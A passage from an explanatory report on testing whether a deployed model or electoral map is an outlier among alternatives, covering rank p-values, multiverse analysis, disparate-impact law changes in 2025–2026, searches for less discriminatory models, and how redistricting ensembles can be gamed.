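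|---|---|---|---|
| Different subsets of the input features | 1,674 | 502 | 1.12 |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 997 | 1.12 |
| Shuffled data order | 959 | 75 | 1.19 |
| Small changes to a trained network | 999 | 54 | 1.18 |

Many models can therefore produce few distinct decisions. The 959 models in the third row are snapshots of neural networks at successive stages of training, and those in the fourth row are altered copies of trained networks. Neither method produces independent draws, so an auditor who put these counts into the rank formula would overstate the evidence.

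Jain and colleagues also considered every possible selection of 250 patients that included as many qualified people as the models' selections did. Even for 100 patients and 25 places, there can be 2 × 10¹⁹ such selections. One that took the sickest patients first had a ratio of 0.86, far below that of any model's selection. But finding it requires knowing who will be ill next year, so the hospital could not have chosen it deliberately. Using these selections as the reference set would hold the hospital to a standard that no model can be expected to meet.

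They are more useful for showing what the models have in common. Depending on the sampling method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients never got a place under any of the models, and comparing those models with one another would not reveal this.

### Varying every design choice

Retraining a model with new seeds changes only the randomness in training and leaves the developers' choices fixed. Suppose the bank's model uses postcodes, and this adds five points to the gap. If the auditor keeps postcodes in every retrained model, all of those models will have the extra five points and the deployed model will look ordinary. To find out whether postcodes matter, the auditor must also train models without them.

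Multiverse analysis builds a comparison set by varying every design choice at once. Psychologists devised it to show how much a finding depends on the researchers' decisions. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) applied it to a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They listed nine decisions, each with two to five options, such as whether to use race as an input, how to group ages and where to set the cut-off for a positive prediction. They then trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations.

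The unfairness score ran from 0 to 1 and was based on the largest difference between any two racial groups in the rate of correct or false positive predictions. The models covered the whole scale, and their scores had little relation to accuracy (a correlation of 0.19). Some of this spread is probably an artefact. The measure compares nine racial groups, the smallest of which made up about 0.01% of the training data, so the predictions for a handful of people can determine the score. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%, which means many of the models would not belong in a sensible Rashomon set.

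The most important decision was whether to split the data into training and test sets purely at random or to keep the proportions of outcomes or racial groups the same in both. Developers might hardly notice this decision, but it accounted for 37.5% of the variation in unfairness, and its interaction with the cut-off accounted for another 31%.

Simson and colleagues also evaluated each finished model in 28 ways, for example by testing it only on residents of Los Angeles or by merging all minority groups into one. For 94.5% of the models, changing only the evaluation could move the score by at least 0.9. An auditor should therefore choose the score and the test population before seeing any results, just as an expert in a redistricting case should choose the scores and elections in advance.

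A multiverse has a target distribution too, even if nobody states it. Counting each combination once makes them all equally probable, so adding two more ways to group ages would give more weight to models that group them. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) counts the random seed among the decisions to vary and recommends that analysts give explicit reasons for every option they exclude. In an audit, these reasons would serve as the neutral criteria. The bank could argue that models without postcodes don't meet its needs, and the auditor could check whether those models are less accurate.

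### An invented example

Suppose the bank gives an auditor its training code and data. The auditor runs the code with new seeds and new random splits of the data until it has produced 999 models that meet the bank's accuracy requirement. The auditor then scores these models and the deployed one on the same held-out applicants. The median gap is 11 points, and nine of the 999 models have a gap at least as large as the deployed model's 15 points. All these numbers are invented. The rank formula gives

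p = (1 + 9) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.01

If the bank had run its code and deployed the first acceptable model, it would have ended up with a gap this large only about one time in 100. The bank's procedure also produces plenty of acceptable models with smaller gaps, which could matter in a disparate-impact case whatever the bank intended. The gap is four points above the median. The other 11 points are typical of the procedure, and the test can't show whether they are justified.

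The calculation assumes that the deployed model came from the same code and data as the others. If the bank trained it two years ago on older records, the change in the data may explain its rank. Even if the assumption holds, the rank has two possible innocent explanations.

One choice to vary is the random seed used in training. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) raises the possibility that, because training is random, a chosen model treats people unfairly by chance. If 200 banks each deployed the first acceptable model they trained, about two would have a p-value of 0.01 or less by chance, and the probability of at least one would be 87%.

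The other is selection on a different measure. Developers often train many models and keep the one that does best on some measure, such as error rate or expected profit. Suppose the bank kept a model with an unusually high expected profit, and eight of the nine models with large gaps are among the 100 most profitable of the 999. Compared with only those 100, the deployed model has a p-value of (1 + 8) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.09. The bank would have picked a model with a large gap without looking at the gap. An auditor should ask for records of how the bank chose its model, because a bank that explains its choice only after the audit could search for a measure that makes the model seem ordinary.

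### From an outlying model to a motive

McWhorter and DeFord accept inferring intent from a map's extreme score, but the inference is weaker for a model. Mapmakers usually have past election results and know which party they belong to. A developer may never have calculated the gap, and may not even have data on applicants' race.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer who wanted to turn away one group would deploy a model this extreme half the time. If the only other explanation is a random seed, the p-value of 0.01 multiplies the odds that the developer had this motive by about 50. But banks lose money by refusing people who would repay, so the starting odds should be much lower than for a legislature that stands to gain seats. If they were 1 to 1,000, they would rise to only 1 to 20. If the bank selected the model for profit, the multiplier would be about 5.6 and the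 odds would rise to only about 1 to 180.

A result typical of the retrained models doesn't clear the developer. For a developer who wanted to exclude a group, choosing inputs or a cut-off that disadvantages the group would be easier than retraining the model hundreds of times to find a random seed that does. Retraining with the same choices would reproduce the effect in every model, so the original model would look ordinary.

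The best evidence of intent will probably come from the bank's records. They might show how many models the developers trained, whether they calculated each model's gap and which models they rejected. Like the unpublished map in Utah, a record showing that the developers had seen the gaps and rejected a more profitable model with a smaller gap would be much stronger evidence of intent than the p-value.

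### Audits of real systems

No research paper appears to report an audit that retrains a deployed model and tests whether the original is an outlier among the retrained versions. Firms or regulators may have run such tests without publishing them. The research described above uses public or simulated data and examines how much models vary or how to search among them. One obstacle to an audit is that the auditor needs access to the firm's training data and code.

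According to *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), many statistical audits test whether a disparity is exactly zero. With enough data, such a test will detect even a trivial disparity, so the paper proposes testing whether the disparity exceeds an allowed size. Neither test shows whether the firm's alternatives would have had a smaller disparity. Comparing a party's seats with its share of the vote has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how many seats the party would have won under other maps.

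*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the redistricting method, for decisions about people in different places, such as loans across a city. Before anyone examines the outcomes, a regulator declares which people are comparable and how much outcomes may vary between areas for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets. The auditor then simulates many sets of outcomes from a fair system that fits this description, and checks whether the real outcomes are more unequal than nearly all of them. The comparison set consists of simulated outcomes, not other models that the firm could have used.

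In tests on simulated cities, the audit was designed to wrongly flag 5% of fair systems. It flagged 15.9% when the description of a fair system left out legitimate differences between areas, and up to 21% when the auditor borrowed a threshold from another population. A gap that is normal in one city may be extreme in another, and setting the threshold separately for each population brought the rate back to between 3.4% and 6.2%. Even then, the audit detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, so passing it would be weak evidence that a system is fair.

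## Searching for a less discriminatory model

Suppose the bank in the invented audit had deployed a model with a gap of 11 points, the median for its training procedure. About half of the 999 retrained models would have a gap at least that large, so the deployed model would not look unusual in the rank test. But suppose one of the 999 has a gap of six points and meets the bank's accuracy requirement. The bank could then have predicted repayment well enough with a much smaller disparity.

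A disparate-impact case can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, so even a typical model can fail. An outlier will usually fail, since nearly all the other acceptable models have smaller gaps. Read literally, the standard protects only the model with the smallest gap, so much of the dispute is about how hard a firm has to look for one with a smaller gap. The Supreme Court's alternative-map rule for racial gerrymandering also depends on whether one better option exists, but challengers in those cases are trying to prove a motive.

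### Three steps in court

The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about hiring and promotion requirements. In 1991 Congress wrote the burdens of proof into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe the three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice that looks neutral leads to different outcomes for a protected group.
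2. The employer may answer that the practice is a business necessity, meaning that it is demonstrably related to an important and legitimate goal.
3. The plaintiff must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The employer must have been able to find it without undue hardship, and it must serve the same goal with a smaller disparity. Otherwise the employer wins.

Suppose a hiring model selects 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. For the first step, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has long used the rule of thumb that two selection rates differ substantially if the lower is less than four fifths of the higher (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*). Here the ratio is 75%, so the plaintiff would probably get past the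 first step. If the employer then shows that the model picks out good workers, the outcome depends on the third step.

### The case for a duty to search

The third step requires the plaintiff to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, usually without the firm's code and data. Title VII also makes an employer liable at this step only if it "refuses" to adopt the alternative, so a firm that never looked for one can argue that it had nothing to refuse.

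In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a law review article that prompted the work of Hays and colleagues, Emily Black and colleagues argue that firms using models for hiring, lending or housing should search for less discriminatory alternatives themselves. A firm can sometimes reduce a disparity this way without losing accuracy, and it is best placed to find such a model because it controls the training. As Black and colleagues read the case law, courts don't expect firms to bear large costs, but a firm can't dismiss an alternative merely because it costs something.

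No federal statute states this duty. It is an inference from the third step, and regulators have only sometimes encouraged it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), for example, used to urge lenders to search for alternatives but has since abandoned disparate impact altogether.

### The law in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can. The most important response for lending came from the CFPB, which finalised a rule in April 2026 that ended the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Under the rule, which took effect on July 21, a neutral criterion counts as discrimination only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and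 the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour a group. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, gives the new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its disparate-impact rules for housing because it believed courts, not agencies, should decide when an unintended effect is unlawful (law firm Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

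Other agencies have changed their rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The Justice Department removed its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* records. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers the same change since made by the Department of Health and Human Services for health care. These changes leave a large gap in enforcement, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce such rules.

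The Justice Department has applied reasoning from redistricting law to hiring. On June 2, 2026, the Supreme Court blocked an order against Alabama's congressional map because the lower court had not considered whether legislators acted in good faith. A week later, the department's Office of Legal Counsel cited that ruling and concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). The office reads the law as covering only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose, and the plaintiff's alternative would have to be equally effective. If courts read "equally" strictly, the tolerance in the definition of the Rashomon set would be zero. The opinion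 does not bind courts, but the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Agencies can change their own rules but cannot repeal statutes, as 14 state attorneys general noted in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. Private plaintiffs therefore still have several ways to sue.

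| Decision | Disparate-impact claims still open to private plaintiffs |
|---|---|
| Mortgages and housing | Fair Housing Act; state law |
| Car loans, credit cards and personal loans | State law in some states; Equal Credit Opportunity Act, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |
| Hiring | Title VII; state law in some states |
| Health care | State law in some states |

Disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act are fairly secure because the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. The Act covers home loans, including second mortgages, but someone refused a car loan may depend on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

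Lawsuits in two federal courts challenge the CFPB rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., and two other organisations sued in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which represents them. A 2024 Supreme Court decision helps the challengers because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

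Private suits over algorithms had begun before these changes. Chien and colleagues found 15 civil enforcement actions up to May 2025, brought by regulators and private parties. Rental applicants in Massachusetts had obtained a settlement from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, and a suit over Workday's software for screening job applicants was pending. Chien and colleagues list the search for an equally accurate, less discriminatory algorithm as one of five areas where research does not yet meet the needs of such cases.

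### The objection that a search could go on forever

Lenders and their advisers object that a firm could never know when it had searched enough, because another model might always be better. In a 2022 post quoted by Hays and colleagues, the consultant Richard Pace wrote that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Official guidance has not settled how much searching is enough. HUD stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and wrote in 2023 that an alternative does not fail simply because it costs somewhat more. Both statements cover the cost of adopting an alternative but not the cost of finding one, which is Pace's main complaint.

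Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. Another model is worth training only if the expected reduction in the gap is more than *c* ÷ *b* points, where *c* is the cost of training the model and *b* is the value the firm places on reducing the gap by one point. The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does.

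Before the search begins, the first of these quantities is easy to find. Suppose a developer will train *n* models and then one more, all independently and with the same procedure. As with the rank formula for p-values, the draws are interchangeable, so each of the *n* + 1 models is equally likely to have the smallest gap if there are no ties. The chance that the last model beats the best of the first *n* is therefore

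1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

After 60 models, the chance is one in 61.

But that figure is an average over all possible searches. A developer who happens to draw 60 poor models has a better chance of improving on them and no way of knowing it. Hays and colleagues therefore prove an upper limit on the chance of improvement, given the models actually drawn:

1 − ((*n* − 1) ÷ α + 1)^(−1 ÷ (*n* − 1))

Here *n* is at least 2 and α is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong at any point in the search. One way to derive the limit is to imagine a gambler.

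1. For some fraction *f*, the gambler bets before each training run that the new model will not be among the best *f* of all the models the procedure can produce. At fair odds, a win multiplies the stake by 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) and a loss wipes it out.
2. The gambler spreads one dollar evenly over all values of *f* from 0 to 1 and leaves every bet running.
3. After *n* models, let *v* be the chance that the next one beats the best so far. The bets with *f* below *v* have always won, and the others have lost everything. Adding up the winners by integration gives ((1 − *v*)^(−(*n* − 1)) − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1) dollars.
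4. In a fair game, one dollar has a chance of at most α of ever growing to 1 ÷ α dollars. The total therefore stays below 1 ÷ α throughout the search with probability at least 1 − α. Solving for *v* gives the limit.

The limit holds simultaneously after every model, so the developer can check it as often as they like without correcting for multiple testing. The most cautious limit on the average improvement assumes that any better model would have no gap at all. The table applies both limits to a search whose best model so far has a gap of eight points.

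| Models trained | Chance that the next is the best, before any results | Upper limit on the chance, given the results (α = 0.05) | Upper limit on the expected reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 44% | 3.5 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 11% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 7.4% | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.99% | 0.08 |

Suppose each model costs the bank $1,000 and the bank values a one-point reduction in the gap at $10,000. It can stop when the last column falls below 0.1 points, which takes about 770 models if the best gap remains eight points. If the bank can justify assuming that very good models are no more common than slightly worse ones, the average improvement is at most half the gap, and about 350 models are enough. The bank can then show the record of the search to a court or its own compliance staff as a certificate. The record includes the value the bank put on a smaller gap, which a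 critic can still argue is too low.

### How soon the gains ran out

Hays and colleagues tried this on public data about incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgages in New York, using three common types of model. For each combination of data and model type, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The gap between white and other applicants often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, the expected gain from training another had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point. In several cases, the expected gain was extremely small after fewer than ten.

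Those figures are the true expected gain, which the researchers could calculate because they treated each full dataset as the entire population. A real developer has only the upper limit, which is much larger than the true expected gain after 60 models. In the experiments, the rule generally stopped the search tens of models too late, and later still with logistic regression and with the mortgage data.

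The whole experiment involved about four million models and would have cost only about $165 on rented computers, or $0.00004 per model. Commercial lenders train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, so each of their models would cost more. Hays and colleagues also expect models trained on larger datasets to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining.

The certificate covers only the procedure that the developer repeated. If every run uses postcodes, the developer can prove that more retraining is pointless without having tried a model that leaves them out. Hays and colleagues therefore present their rule as one part of a wider search, in which a firm that knows when to stop retraining can put its effort into other changes.

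One inexpensive way to search is to try different types of model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) propose comparing types, such as logistic regressions and random forests, as the minimum a lender should do. Most of them work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which is suing the CFPB, but their reply to the cost objection doesn't depend on that. Developers often compare several types for accuracy anyway, and computing each one's gap adds little work.

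A developer can also aim for a small gap directly. When Hays and colleagues used Fairlearn, a software package that limits the gap during training, the whole distribution of gaps moved downward. This is probably more efficient than trying random seeds, but it carries a legal risk because the program uses applicants' race during training. Chien and colleagues report that some scholars consider race-aware systems unlawful discrimination in themselves, while others accept them with safeguards. After *Callais*, a challenger's map may not use race as a criterion. A court that extended this rule to models could reject an alternative because its developer had looked for a smaller racial gap.

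### Finding the best alternative exactly

Random retraining can make a better model seem unlikely but cannot prove that none exists. Proving that is hard in general. Suppose a bank's model sorts applicants into 40 categories, and the bank may reverse its decision for any of them. Each reversal lowers accuracy somewhat and narrows the gap somewhat. To narrow the gap as much as possible within a limit on lost accuracy, the bank must choose among 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of reversals. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly.

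This difficulty gives firms less of an excuse than it might seem. Programs can quickly find an answer within 1% of the best one, and can solve the problem exactly if the accuracy figures are rounded to, say, a hundredth of a point. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas also found computational limits on the search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, but describe them as weak in a formal sense. In any case, the third legal step requires only a better model, not the best one.

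For linear models such as logistic regressions, the least discriminatory model can sometimes be found exactly. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), by Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun, presents a method that looks for the linear model with the smallest disparity that still meets fixed performance requirements. Exact solvers of this kind track the smallest disparity found so far and a proven lower limit for every model in the class. The search ends when the two are equal. The result is either a better model, which a plaintiff could take to court, or a proof that no linear model with those inputs does better on those data. A neural network or a model with different inputs might still do better.

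### Alternatives that fail on new applicants

Even an exact search can find a model that is better only on the data used to judge it. The lookup model from the previous section is the extreme example. Laufer and colleagues argue that any workable definition of a less discriminatory model must also include a judgement about what is reasonable.

Held-out data don't fully solve the problem if the developer uses them to choose among many models. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 15 points, with approval rates of 60% and 45%, and the developer tests each one on a fresh sample of 500 applicants from each group. The measured gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The smallest of the 100 measured gaps would therefore be about seven points, less than half the true gap. This understatement is usually smaller when the models share test data, because their errors are then similar. For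 their guarantee to hold with finite data, Hays and colleagues have to assume that this kind of understatement does not shrink as the search continues.

The simplest safeguard is to set aside another group of applicants and test only the chosen model on them. A plaintiff who presents an alternative should have to do this too. The problem is milder in redistricting, because the precincts are fixed and only the voters' behaviour can change.

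### What an outsider can establish

All these searches require access to the firm's code and data. Cen and colleagues consider a plaintiff who has neither and wants to challenge a hiring tool that evaluates written applications and video interviews. Training a comparable model would cost too much. The firm can claim that its model and data are trade secrets, and a judge may agree. Methods that compute the full range of possible models can handle a short list of recorded facts but not text or video.

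They propose that the plaintiff show that a better model exists without having to build one. Every possible model can be plotted by its gap and its prediction error. The Pareto frontier is the curve of models whose error cannot be reduced without widening the gap. If the firm's model lies on this curve, no less discriminatory alternative performs as well. If it lies far from the curve, many such alternatives exist, and the distance suggests how easily the firm could have found one.

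Tracing the frontier for a large model would normally require training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how an upper limit on the frontier moves as models and datasets grow. A plaintiff can fit the formula with as few as seven small models and then extrapolate to the size of the firm's model. This requires test data, which both sides already need for the first two legal steps. The firm would have to supply a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the firm trained it on, but this is much less than handing over the model.

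The method is promising but has not yet been tested in a real dispute. The formula applies to only one measure of error and one measure of disparity, the gap in selection rates. It relies on assumptions about how the data arise, and the experiments testing those assumptions used synthetic data. An opposing expert would certainly object that the extrapolation could be wrong if large models behave differently from small ones. A judge might also want to see an actual model, much as the Supreme Court now expects challengers in racial-gerrymandering cases to produce an actual map.

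## Biased decisions that do not look unusual

Retrained models all learn from the same records. If those records are slanted against a group, the models will tend to be slanted too, and the deployed one will look typical. A decision can also look typical because somebody who knew about the test designed it to pass.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial tool that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as a dedicated team of nurses. The tool scored patients by using one year's insurance claims to predict their costs in the next. It did not use race. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

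The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But the programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

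Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

The rank test would probably have missed this. Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own model to predict cost, and only 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black, so the commercial tool looks slightly better by comparison. This is one model rather than an ensemble, but models trained with other random seeds would still learn from the same hospital spending on Black patients.

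### Why shared bias cancels out

The test would miss the bias in this invented example. Suppose illness is equally common in groups X and Y, but a hospital spends $2,000 per illness on patients in X and $1,500 on patients in Y. It enrols anyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, so a patient in X needs three illnesses to qualify and a patient in Y needs four. Suppose also that 20% of each group have at least three illnesses and 12% have at least four. If the hospital predicted costs perfectly, it would enrol 20% of X and 12% of Y, a gap of eight percentage points between equally sick groups.

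Suppose an auditor retrains the model 999 times. The gaps range from six to ten points, and 499 of them are at least as large as the deployed model's gap of eight. The rank formula gives p = (1 + 499) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.5, so the deployed model does not look unusual. If the auditor instead trains 999 models to predict the number of illnesses, their gaps might range from −2 to 2 points. None would reach eight, and p would be 0.001.

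In general, the gap of model *i* is *s* + *e*ᵢ, where *s* is the part that all the models share and *e*ᵢ is the part that varies. The deployed model's gap is *s* + *e*₀. Since both gaps include *s*, another model's gap is at least as large as the deployed model's exactly when *e*ᵢ is at least *e*₀. The p-value is therefore the same whether *s* is zero points or 80. The comparison can detect bias in the choice among the alternatives, but not in the data or rules common to all of them.

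This is an advantage in redistricting, where much of the shared part comes from political geography, which mapmakers do not control. In the health-care case, the shared part came from the developer's own decision to predict cost.

### How far to widen the comparison

To detect this kind of bias, an auditor has to vary the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on three labels, one of which was avoidable costs (those of emergency visits and hospital stays). They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each label.

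| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all chronic illnesses that the top 3% account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Someone has to decide what the programme is for before an auditor can use an accuracy requirement to choose which of these models belong in the reference set. The third model is much worse than the first at finding expensive patients, so a strict tolerance on that measure would exclude it. If accuracy means finding sick patients, the auditor would exclude the first model instead.

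A firm usually defines its own purpose, so it could defend the narrow comparison by saying it wanted to predict cost. That defence is weaker if the firm sold the tool as a way to find patients who need help. In this case the developer accepted the criticism, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients, and worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health. With the new label, the excess illness among Black patients relative to white patients with the same score fell by 84%.

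Counting illnesses is not a perfect label either, since people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. The reference set also has no natural limit. An auditor could keep widening it by varying the inputs, the cut-off and the number of places, until it included models that no hospital would consider. A sensible compromise is to report the result at each stage. If a model is ordinary among those with the same label and inputs but extreme once the label varies, the label is the likely source of the bias, and the hospital or a court can then argue about whether using that label was justified.

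Maps can share a bias too, because every plan in an ensemble uses the same precincts. Local officials draw the precincts in many states, and Najt and colleagues warn that officials could manipulate those boundaries to change which plans look normal, a tactic the paper calls "metamandering". The researchers demonstrated the risk on a 36 × 36 grid with two districts, where one party held the left 60% of the cells. They added diagonal links between some of the cells, which changed which cells counted as neighbours without moving any voters. The share of sampled plans in which the party won both districts fell from about 35% to 0.3%. When the party held the bottom 60% instead, the same links raised that share from 34% to 69%. Real precinct maps may be much less sensitive than this artificial grid, and Najt and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of their sensitivity.

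### The extreme outlier hypothesis

The same experiment gave different results with two similar samplers. Both made the two districts by splitting a random spanning tree. The first gave each link a random weight and took the tree with the lowest total weight, while the second chose among all spanning trees with equal probability. On the grid with the added links, the party with the left 60% of the cells won both districts in 0.3% of the first sampler's plans and 19% of the second's. A plan that gave that party both districts would therefore be an extreme outlier in the first ensemble but ordinary in the second.

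Courts have generally assumed that this doesn't happen with real maps. Najt and colleagues named this assumption the extreme outlier hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, it is "implausibly difficult" to construct two distributions of plans that both hold up as baselines under scrutiny by hostile experts but identify different extreme outliers. To disprove it, someone would have to turn one set of legal requirements into two reasonable samplers that disagree about which plans are extreme. If the hypothesis is false, whoever chooses the baseline can manipulate the result.

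The Utah ensembles disagreed, but the programs had followed different rules, so the disagreement is not a counterexample. The seven-state study by Tapp and colleagues is more encouraging. Changing the technical details of recombination moved the average result by only a fraction of a seat in Ohio and Florida. But an outlier test depends on the extremes, which can change even when the average does not.

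In *Is the Science of Redistricting Possible in an Adversarial Legal System?*, Tam (2026), who testified for Pennsylvania's legislative leaders under the name Wendy Tam Cho, is more sceptical. She ran recombination and sequential Monte Carlo on the 25 Florida precincts with 927 valid plans, and neither method reproduced the distribution of a partisan score across all 927. A sampler she had helped develop came much closer.

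As in the Montana comparison, the complete list treats all plans as equally probable. Neither of the other methods is designed to do this, as Tam acknowledges for recombination, so the mismatch is not in itself a sampling error. Recombination also seemed to miss some types of plan entirely, which would be a more serious fault. Tam is right to ask why a court should prefer the spanning-tree distribution. The need to avoid winding districts supports some preference for compactness, but not one particular formula.

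The evidence supports the hypothesis for plans as extreme as Ohio's in 2025. For a plan near the legal limit, the choice among defensible samplers could decide the case.

### Advantage within the normal range

Even if every ensemble agrees, a party can still choose a plan that favors it within the normal range. For example, Ohio's mapmakers could choose a plan that would give Democrats five seats based on the 2018 vote for governor. That seat count would look ordinary, although it is two below the most common result in the ensemble. The 2022 plan had five Democratic seats by this measure, but an unusual asymmetry between the parties revealed its bias.

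A party can get a biased plan that doesn't look unusual without drawing one itself. If the law rejects only the most extreme 5% of plans, the party can generate a neutral ensemble, rank the plans by how much they help it, and adopt the one at the 94th percentile. The party would then have chosen the plan for partisan advantage, even though the sampler used no partisan data to generate it.

These advantages add up across states. Suppose one party controls redistricting in 20 states, and the number of seats it wins under neutral plans has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each. If the seat counts roughly follow a bell curve, a plan that is 1.6 standard deviations above average passes a 5% test and gains the party about 1.3 seats. Twenty such plans gain about 26 seats. If every state picked a neutral plan at random, most of the gains and losses would cancel, and the total would have a standard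 deviation of only about 3.6 seats (0.8 × √20). The combined gain is about seven times that. A test of all 20 states together would detect it easily, but a state court judges only its own state's map under that state's law.

A plan just inside the limit can still be evidence of partisan intent. Only 5% of neutral plans fall between the 90th and 95th percentiles. If partisan mapmakers who know the limit would choose a plan in that range half the time, seeing one there multiplies the odds of partisan intent by ten. If the law treats every passing plan as fair, this evidence goes unused.

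### Optimising maps to pass

Mapmakers have good tools for finding such plans. *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts* (2020) describes one that is simple to program. It runs a neutral chain in bursts of a few steps, starting each burst from the most extreme plan found in the previous one. Researchers developed the technique to look for majority-minority districts, but it also works for party seats. In *The Promise of Computational Redistricting* (2026), Amunson, Becker and colleagues expect that after the 2030 census mapmakers may search through billions of plans by algorithm instead of drawing districts one at a time.

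Fixed limits on fairness scores offer little protection against this kind of search. Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024), in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, used short bursts to maximise one party's seats while keeping a score within a preset range, such as an efficiency gap of at most 8%. They could get around each of the four scores they tried, and they found a single plan that gave a party an extreme number of seats while keeping all four within their limits. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020) also uses computer-generated plans to prove that mapmakers can easily game symmetry standards, like the one in Utah's S.B. 1011. A plan can also be heavily biased but score well on compactness and similar criteria, which the political scientists Bernard Grofman and Jonathan Cervas call a "stealth gerrymander".

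An ensemble test is harder to evade, because an extreme number of seats would itself stand out. The short-bursts paper expresses confidence that a neutral ensemble built from the enacted rules would expose extreme plans found by optimisation. This is probably right for a mapmaker who takes as many seats as possible, but it doesn't cover one who stops just short of an extreme number.

Brubach, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020), in *Meddling Metrics*, come closest to testing that case. They used a 5 × 5 grid, which can be divided into five equal districts in 4,006 ways, and considered all 3,268,760 ways to place 15 supporters of one party among the 25 voters. Their rule banned any plan whose seat count occurred in fewer than 2% of the 4,006 plans. In about half of the placements, the majority party could still choose an allowed plan that gave it all five seats with 60% of the vote. The proportion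 would be different in real states, which have many more voters per district and more rules, but a ban on outliers can still allow large advantages.

In most of the other placements, the majority party could get around the ban by voting strategically. In the nine-cell state, for example, party A holds the left two columns, and the plan with three rows is illegal because it is the only one of the ten that gives A three seats. Suppose the plan in force has a straight district along the top and two L-shaped districts below it, one of which contains three A voters, including the one in the central cell.

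1. The central voter votes for B. Party A still wins that district by two votes to one, so it loses nothing.
2. On the recorded votes, the three rows now give A only two seats, because B appears to win the middle row. Eight of the ten plans give A two seats, so the rows look ordinary and A can legally adopt them.
3. At the next election, the central voter returns to A, which wins all three districts.

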